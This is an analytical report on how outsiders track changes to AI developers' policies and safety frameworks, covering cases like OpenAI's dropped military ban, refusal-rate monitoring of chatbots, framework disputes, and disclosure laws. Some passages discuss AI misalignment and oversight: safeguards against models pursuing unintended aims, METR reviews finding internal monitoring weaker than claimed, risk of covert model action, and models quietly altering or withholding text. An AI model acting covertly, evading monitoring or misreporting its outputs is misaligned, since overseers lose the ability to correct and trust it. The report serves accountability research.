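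Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, anticipated something like this from the text alone. She told The Intercept in January 2024 that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. This is the best evidence in the five cases that a careful reader could learn something from a deletion.

However, the old ban had also been a poor guide to conduct. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. By the time of the edit, US military personnel seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

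### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the company did not renew the contract and published principles for its AI work. The principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue": weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights.

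*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that Google's list of work it would refuse was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed the list on 4 February. The text that replaced it, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), describes how Google will carry out the work it accepts, and promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

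Journalists noticed the change the same day. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a spokesperson sent them a newly published blog post in which Google argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". The change was fairly public, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. Google's explanation also suggested a change of approach, whereas OpenAI had at first said its edit was for clarity.

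On a single day in July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic and xAI. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had just withdrawn a pledge like Google's, so Google might well have received its contract without changing its principles.

The old principles might not have ruled out the contract either. In 2018 Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The announcement of a general contract does not show that the deletion foretold a change in conduct. Showing that would require evidence that Google later supplied AI for a weapon, or for the kind of surveillance it had pledged to avoid.

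### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

Tax-exempt US nonprofits describe their mission in an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 *Return*, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, it was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" was missing while reviewing the form.

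OpenAI's mission statement included "safely" in only two filings, those for 2022 and 2023, although Fortune (2026) reported that the word had appeared in every filing before 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the wording by putting the statements from 2016 to 2024 into version-control software, which displays each year's edits as a diff. The statements before 2022 mentioned safety in other ways. In 2016, for instance, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". The 2024 statement was the first that did not mention safety at all.

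As Willison points out, the IRS can use the statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. The wording therefore has some legal weight, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct. The new sentence closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company may have replaced its earlier description of the mission with a more familiar one. "Safely benefits humanity" still appears on the second page of the 2024 return, in a passage about the company's new Safety and Security Committee. A program that searched the whole form for the phrase would have found it in both years.

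The order of events does not suggest that the new wording was a forecast either. OpenAI completed its restructuring into a for-profit company on 28 October 2025, almost three weeks before Altman signed the tax return. Fortune connected the wording with the restructuring, which explains the loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" better than the loss of "safely".

The word "safely" also does not refer to any particular practice, whereas the military ban at least suggested watching for military customers. Critics could therefore treat almost any later dispute about safety at OpenAI as confirmation that the missing word had mattered, and the company's defenders could dismiss every such dispute.

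### Anthropic's missing White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic and several other developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release. In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed these from the web page where it tracked such commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which gave people reason to suspect that Anthropic was adjusting to the new administration.

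Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project's posts that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. According to the article, Clark meant that the removal was unintentional, but in the quoted remarks he does not explain how it happened.

The later record supports Clark. The commitments are fourth on the list in Anthropic (2025), a copy of the page last updated on 28 August 2025. On the same page, Anthropic describes research on discriminatory outputs and its membership of an industry group for sharing information about risks. This is the company's own account, so it can't prove that Anthropic kept every promise, but nothing in it suggests that the company backed away from them. Removing the list would not have ended the commitments either. In the September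 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues.

An earlier copy from Anthropic (2024), last updated on 19 November 2024, also has the commitments in fourth place. Anyone who compared only these two copies would have missed the removal and avoided the false alarm.

### The supposed ban on medical and legal advice

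On 29 October 2025 OpenAI merged several sets of usage rules into one list. Rumours soon spread that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. Kang (2025) reported on 3 November, in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any legal or medical advice".

KnowTechie compared the old and new wording. The new policy rules out "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The old one warned against "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without a qualified person. The restriction was therefore not new, and it had never covered all advice. It applied to how customers used ChatGPT, not to what ChatGPT would answer.

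OpenAI denied the reports within days. *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions* (Kanchwala, 2025) quotes Karan Singhal, the company's head of health AI, as saying "Model behaviour remains unchanged." The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that OpenAI's changelog contained only a note about making the policies universal.

The reports were wrong about how ChatGPT would behave, but Singhal's further claim that this was "not a new change to our terms" is slightly too strong. The terms no longer list financial advice as an example, and KnowTechie understood the revision to clarify that the rule covers all of OpenAI's products. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a lawyer, Oliver Roberts, who called the new wording "just a shift in liability". OpenAI did not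 answer Bloomberg Government's question about the purpose of the new terms.

A diff could easily have added to the confusion, since a program may mark an old rule as new when a company merges and rewords documents.

Alerts can be useful even when the changes they report don't predict a company's conduct. Questions about the military ban led OpenAI to explain which work it had in mind, and the Midas Project's posts led Anthropic to reaffirm its commitments in public. Both responses gave outsiders a new statement to compare with the company's later conduct.

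### Why the cases cannot establish prediction

The table shows how long each change took to attract public attention, and when the related conduct occurred.

| Change | Date | Time until noticed | Related conduct | Timing of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban | 10 January 2024 | 2 days | DARPA project; Anduril partnership | Before the edit; 11 months after |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge | 4 February 2025 | Same day | Defense Department contract, which the pledge might have allowed | 5 months after |
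| OpenAI drops "safely" | Signed 17 November 2025 | About 3 months | Restructuring | 3 weeks before |
| Anthropic removes its White House commitments | By early March 2025 | Unclear | No known change | None |
| OpenAI rewords its rule on professional advice | 29 October 2025 | 5 days | No known change | None |

We can't infer from these five cases that deletions predict conduct three times in five, or one time in five, because people picked the cases with hindsight, as with Baxter. If OpenAI had never worked with the armed forces, few people would now cite the edit. Willison's diffs include a less famous deletion from 2018, when OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Thousands of other edits have attracted no attention.

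A handful of famous cases cannot show whether deleting a commitment predicts a change in conduct. That requires comparing how often conduct changes after a deletion with how often it changes when the wording stays the same. Suppose developers deleted 1,000 commitments and changed the relevant conduct within a year in 100 of those cases. Journalists would have 100 true stories in which the deletion came first. If developers also changed their conduct in 10% of the cases where the wording stayed the same, the deletions would have had no predictive value.

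A company may also change a policy because it has already decided to change its conduct, as OpenAI's work with DARPA suggests. The edit still gives outsiders early warning if it appears before the public announcement. But in such a case the edit probably did not cause the conduct, and pressing the company to restore the deleted sentence might not have changed what it did.

### Designing a proper test

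A researcher would have to start from the edits instead of the events that people remember. The test could work like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of developers and documents, and log every deleted or weakened clause as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone reports it.
2. For each clause, write down what conduct the old wording ruled out or required, what public evidence would show that the conduct had changed, and a deadline, such as twelve months. Publish the log at once so that nobody can adjust it later.
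3. Match each clause with an unchanged one from the same developer on a similar subject, and define its outcome in the same way.
4. At the deadline, show the old wording of every clause and the public evidence to people who do not know which clauses the developer changed, and ask them whether its conduct changed.

Testing whether deletions foretold conduct requires a comparison with unchanged clauses, because developers are also accused of departing from policies they have not edited. Gallagher describes a dispute over whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its existing framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If such disputes are common, a change in conduct after a deletion is weaker evidence than it seems that the deletion foretold it.

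Under these rules, the results for the five cases depend heavily on how the outcomes are defined. If the outcome for the military ban were "announces new work for armed forces within twelve months", the Anduril partnership would count, since it was announced about five weeks before the deadline, but the $200 million contract would come too late. If the outcome were "helps to develop a weapon", the judges would have to decide whether a defence against drones is a weapon. The DARPA project would not count under either definition, because it was public before the edit.

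The researcher would probably have to leave out the deletion of "safely", since nobody could define an outcome for it that both critics and supporters would accept. The researcher would log the change to the rule on professional advice as a deletion only if the missing reference to financial advice counted as one. The removal of Anthropic's White House commitments should stay in the log, even though the company put them back. Dropping restored clauses would make deletions look like better predictors than they were for someone who received the alert in March 2025.

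Differences in what companies disclose would create a bias that is difficult to remove. A company whose policy still bans military use has a reason to keep a military contract quiet, while a company that has dropped the ban can announce the contract in a press release. Outsiders would therefore find more changed conduct after deletions even if the true rates were the same with and without a deletion. Researchers could reduce the bias by using records kept by third parties, such as government contract databases, but these exist for only a few subjects.

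### How many clauses a test would need

Suppose that developers change their conduct within a year for 10% of unchanged clauses and 30% of deleted ones. This would be a large difference, and a useful one to know about. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of clauses needed in each group:

> n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7))² / (0.3 − 0.1)²
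>
> n = (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04 = 61.5, or 62 after rounding up

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The 0.2 in the first square root is the average of the two rates. With 62 clauses in each group, a researcher would expect about 6 changes in conduct among the unchanged clauses and 19 among the deleted ones. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10% versus 20%, would require a much larger sample of 199 clauses per group.

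Zhu counted 230 commitments that developers had weakened, removed or relocated in twelve revisions of their safety frameworks, and about as many that they had kept. Both counts are well above 62, but the formula assumes that the clauses are independent, and they are not. A developer that decides to seek military customers may delete three related clauses at once, and a single contract would then appear to confirm all three.

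Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of clauses in each batch, such as those deleted in a single revision, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the outcomes within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten clauses per batch and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the test would need 174 deleted clauses instead of 62. If all the clauses in a batch had the same outcome, each batch would count as one observation, and the test would need 62 revisions.

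Zhu's 230 weakened commitments average about 19 per revision. They would be equivalent to about 50 independent clauses if ρ were 0.2, somewhat short of 62, and to about 23 if ρ were 0.5. Nobody knows the true value, and a researcher would also have to leave out the vaguest commitments. Comparing deleted and unchanged clauses from the same revision would help by cancelling out some of what they have in common.

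Adding usage policies and privacy policies would supply many more revisions, but mostly from the same few developers. OpenAI's move into defence work, for example, could lead to changes in its usage policy, its public principles and its terms for government customers. A researcher who treated each change as a separate successful prediction would count one decision three times.

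## Unchanged text, changed conduct: what comparison cannot see

When a company deletes a promise before changing its conduct, outsiders can at least cite the old wording. But a developer can also change its conduct without editing its policy, as xAI did when it released a model above its own limit for dishonesty. A program that compares versions of the policy can't detect this, so outsiders have to test the models or get evidence from inside the company.

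### A revised Model Spec and fewer refusals

Model behaviour documents are the easiest kind to check against conduct, because anyone with an account can question a model and see whether the answer fits the text. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec, keeps earlier versions online and publishes the text on GitHub, which tracks changes to files, so running a diff on two versions takes minutes.

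Anthropic's constitution for Claude is harder to compare with its earlier version. In January 2026 the company replaced a short list of principles from 2023 with a long document explaining how it wants Claude to think and behave, and a diff of the two would mark almost everything as changed. Anthropic also said that some of its specialised models did not fully fit the new document, so a reader can't assume it describes every model the company runs.

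OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025 and announced that it would prioritize "intellectual freedom". If the company followed the new text, its models should have become more willing to discuss contested subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of this. It describes AI Watchman, a system that gives models the same task every two weeks and publishes how often they refuse it.

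The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched each topic with about ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all, and fixed the version of each page so that later edits would not affect the results. AI Watchman prompts each model to "repeat after me" the text of each page. Encyclopedia text should rarely trigger a refusal, so a refusal may reveal something about how the developer treats the subject.

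The system covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it tests in English and Chinese. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. The table shows average refusal rates and how many pages each system refused on some dates but not others.

| System | Refusal rate | Pages with inconsistent results |
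|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |

Unsurprisingly, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

GPT-5 refused less often than the older GPT-4.1, which Dai and colleagues say confirms OpenAI's own description of GPT-5. The difference also seems to fit the revised Model Spec, but OpenAI released both models after the February 2025 revision. AI Watchman's regular tests began that summer, so it has no results for an OpenAI chatbot from before the revision.

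Much of the difference may also have nothing to do with contested subjects. GPT-4.1 often declined on the grounds that a page was too long. Length accounted for 69.8% of its refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Leaving these out, and assuming that the shares apply to the average rates in the table, gives:

> GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) = 1.2%
>
> GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) = 1.1%

On this calculation, the two models refused for reasons other than length about equally often. But some of the refusals that cited length may have been about the subject. GPT-4.1 said that a page on the persecution of Uyghurs was too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times across the rounds of testing.

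Models can also withhold text without saying so. GPT-5 sometimes offers a summary or a version with passages removed. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different one describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves such answers out of its refusal rate because finding them would take too much manual work. OpenAI and other developers are moving from flat refusals to partial answers, so a falling refusal rate could mean that a model has become more open or only that it refuses less directly.

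### Shifts that OpenAI did not announce

AI Watchman reports two sudden increases in refusals that did not match any announced policy change. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% the following week. Texas legislators were then debating a bill to let private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication, and they passed it on 3 September.

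The percentages make these changes look bigger than they were. The 20% for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the 30% for GPT-4.1 came from three. AI Watchman also tracks 52 categories across five sets of results, and a few of those 260 series are likely to jump in any month even if no developer has changed anything.

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some of the requests 100 times each. The model refused to repeat the page "History of abortion" every time. When asked to repeat the page "Abortion", it explicitly refused 88 times and failed in less obvious ways the other 12. It never refused to repeat an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". These results show that GPT-4.1's refusals were not due to chance.

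The repeated requests are weaker evidence that the reluctance was new. The researchers made them only after seeing the increase, so they had no comparable figures from August. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, but it refused 75 of 100 repeated requests for it. If the model had always refused that page three times in four, two single tests would differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) without any change in the model. The paper concludes that refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems reasonable, but it describes no repeated requests for the Israel pages, where the larger increase appeared.

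The measurement method also changed over the summer. From 15 August, when a model refused a page because of its length, the system retried with a shortened text, so earlier results are not fully comparable with later ones. GPT-5 worded its refusals differently from GPT-4.1. The program detects refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't repeat", and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. With an outdated list, a program would report that a model had stopped refusing when only the wording of its refusals had changed.

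Repeating every request would solve the problem of random variation but would be expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly tests of these few models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Sending each request 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million. It would be cheaper to send each request once, as AI Watchman does, and then repeat those whose results have changed, preferably along with some whose results have not.

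Testing and text comparison each provide evidence that the other lacks. A diff can show that OpenAI rewrote a passage on sensitive subjects, but finding out whether its models changed requires a test. If the test shows that a model now refuses certain pages, outsiders still can't tell whether anyone at the company decided that it should. When refusals rise and the Model Spec stays the same, the cause could be a new filter, a side effect of training or an unpublished policy. Outsiders can then at least ask OpenAI what caused the rise, though they need a saved copy of the Model Spec from the right week to know that the text had stayed the same.

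### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

It is much harder for outsiders to test whether a developer has applied the safeguards in its safety framework than whether a chatbot will repeat a Wikipedia page, because most of the safeguards operate inside the company. In two disputes from February 2026, critics accused OpenAI and Google of departing from frameworks that neither company had edited. Gallagher describes both cases for the Midas Project, which investigated them, so this account of the companies' replies comes from a critic.

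GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classed as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model, meaning protections in case the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

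OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. This distinction is sensible, since a model that needs constant direction has fewer opportunities to pursue its own aims. But OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, so on its own reading it could not reliably tell when the requirement applied.

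Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had spotted the weaker promise on fine-tuned models, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous, and so did the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI therefore decided what its own rule meant at a time when a stricter reading would have been inconvenient. It might have read the rule the same way without that pressure, but it could have published its reading earlier.

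A diff could not have revealed any of this. The critics compared the framework with one model's safety report, much as AI Lab Watch had done with xAI. If OpenAI later rewrites the disputed passage to match its interpretation, a diff will show the edit, and the company could fairly call it a clarification. But a reader would have to know about the dispute to see that the new wording would have excused a past decision.

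### Deep Think and the earlier model's evaluations

Google's case depended on facts that outsiders did not have. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

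The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had also run extra safety evaluations, which supported the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on this new model. If so, people used the new model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

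The difference in scores does not prove that the weights differ, because a mode designed for harder reasoning should beat the ordinary model even with the same weights. But the framework's promise concerns performance, and a score more than twice as high is hard to call immaterial. Google's second reply is a better defence than its first. If the company did evaluate the update before release, it may have kept its promise, and the remaining complaint is that it did not publish the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise, because they have seen neither the evaluations nor confirmation of which model was running.

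In both disputes, public documents were enough to raise a reasonable suspicion. OpenAI's critics could go further because the company had described its safeguards, so that dispute was mostly about what a rule meant. Someone would have to see Google's records to settle the dispute with Google.

### Evidence from inside the company

Sometimes outsiders do not even have a suspicion to follow up. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. A diff of the company's policies would not have revealed the gap, and a tester with an ordinary account would presumably have found the filters working. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed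 it in its August 2026 risk report.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supports this rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has found. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent or limit much of the harm. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of models inside the company.

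Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

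Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that readers with only the public version have to presume that nothing worse was left out. Readers who presumed this would have trusted the monitoring too much. Comparing the report with earlier ones would not have helped, because a diff cannot show a passage that the company never published.

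The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the records behind it, so they depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down for its own staff. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

Reviewers with more access can check a company's summary against its data. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to be much evidence about the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion,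 but because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

METR's later work on the August report shows how much a company's public and private wording can differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

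The difference matters because doubling the speed of AI progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR in effect compared two versions of the same report, and the most informative sentence was in the non-public version.

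Evaluators with access can also learn when a developer's staff began using a model. Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026 Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. METR learned when some models had become available to most of the company's staff. An outsider who dates a developer's progress by its public releases would miss the months in which a model was already helping to build its successor.

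Even this evidence left a lot of uncertainty. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

Readers outside the company could check little of this reasoning. METR's evaluators write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Competitors probably would use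 such details, so the reason is serious, but the redactions also let Anthropic control which evidence the public sees.

A partial remedy is to let the evaluator judge the redactions too. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, and METR assessed the company's decisions about what to remove. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's claim that it had good reasons for removing them.

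Access to a developer's records can show whether it follows its policy, but can't make an undemanding policy stricter. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework is easy to comply with. An auditor who reads only the current version might never learn that an earlier one required more.

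## Disclosure laws: what developers must say when they revise

Until recently, no law required developers to explain why they had weakened their safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on revisions. All three ask developers to give reasons, but none requires them to identify every commitment they changed.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

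The rule on revisions matters because developers must follow their frameworks but may rewrite them. A company that expects to break a commitment can weaken it first, as long as it publishes the new text and a reason. The law does not require it to keep the old version online, so readers may have the reason but no earlier text to check it against.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". Zhu applies the similar term "material change" to single commitments, whereas the statute refers to the framework as a whole. A developer could therefore argue that softening one promise in a long document is not a material modification. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but this requirement does not cover "material modification" because the law does not define it.

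The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on revisions as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks the two states require as identical. The texts differ slightly, however, in that New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and California's lacks those two words.

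New York's law also creates an oversight office that can add publication requirements by regulation. The office could probably require developers to publish a list of changes without new legislation.

The EU's rules come from a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must attach a changelog to each update of their framework, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days.

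The regulator therefore learns of a revision quickly, but the public may not. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories need only publish a summary of their framework, and only when this is needed to reduce risks.

| | California | New York | EU code |
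|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Duty on revision | New text and justification within 30 days | New text and justification within 30 days | Changelog, and delivery to the AI Office within five business days |
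| What the public sees | Framework and justification, with redactions | Framework and justification, with redactions | Sometimes a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act itself, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

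### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and no case over a framework revision seems to have become public by early December 2026.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 looks like an obvious candidate. xAI had stated in the previous version that it complied with SB 53. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the new one and found no account of them. If these changes added up to a material modification, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu missed. But a regulator can check whether a justification exists much more easily than whether a company kept a vaguely worded promise.

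The fine might not deter a large company. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with Anthropic's annual revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $600 million.

SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General could try to use this against a changelog that describes a weakened commitment as a clarification. The case would be hard to win if the staff who wrote the changelog sincerely believed the change was a clarification.

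Federal law could still override the state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York acted shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not seem to have passed a law that would do so. California's duty therefore still appeared to be in force in early December, with New York's due to start within weeks.

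### Giving a reason and listing the changes

Suppose SB 53 had applied to the invented framework in the first section. The developer might have published this justification for its edits:

> We have updated our approach to pre-release testing because our own staff can now test models faster and in more depth.

This may be a good reason for using the company's own staff, but a reader would not learn that some models no longer need testing or that the findings may stay private. The EU's changelog has to explain how and why the framework changed, but "we updated our testing process" might be enough. Zhu argues that a general description like this can satisfy either regime, even though such descriptions only hinted at about a third of the material changes in the study.

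A list of the same changes would look like this:

| Subject | Old commitment | New commitment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Every new model | Every major new model | Weaker |
| Tester | Outside experts | The developer | Weaker |
| Findings | Will publish | May publish | Weaker |

The table shows exactly what the developer gave up, but readers also need the justification to judge whether the developer had a good reason for the revision.

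### Silent changes before and after January 2026

Zhu found that the share of silent changes rose after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, from 60% in the three revisions before (92 of 153 changes) to 67% in the five after (160 of 239). These are strict rates, which count a hint as silence. The lenient rate also rose, from 23% to 35%. If having to justify revisions made developers more open, both rates should have fallen.

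This does not show that the law made disclosure worse. If every change were independent, a seven-point gap in the strict rate would arise by chance about one time in six. The changes are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The two periods also include different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's strict rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. Both averages leave out xAI's unexplained changes. Counting all those changes as silent would give almost the same result for both periods, 69% before January 2026 and 72% after.

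January 2026 is also an imperfect dividing line. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a month before Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework, which Zhu puts in the earlier group. SB 53's duty may not have applied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document.

A better test would track the documents developers use to comply with the law and compare them with those of developers it doesn't cover. Zhu's figures show that most material changes were still silent after developers had to start justifying their revisions, but they can't show whether the law had a small effect in either direction.

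### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Zhu would also accept a redline. That would make the duty easier to meet but less useful, because a redline does not show which edits are material or whether they weaken a commitment.

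Preparing the redline and the list of changes would take a modest amount of staff time. A program can produce a redline in seconds, and a small revision may have only a few material changes. Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86. If describing and checking each one took half an hour, the list would take 43 hours, or about a week of one person's time.

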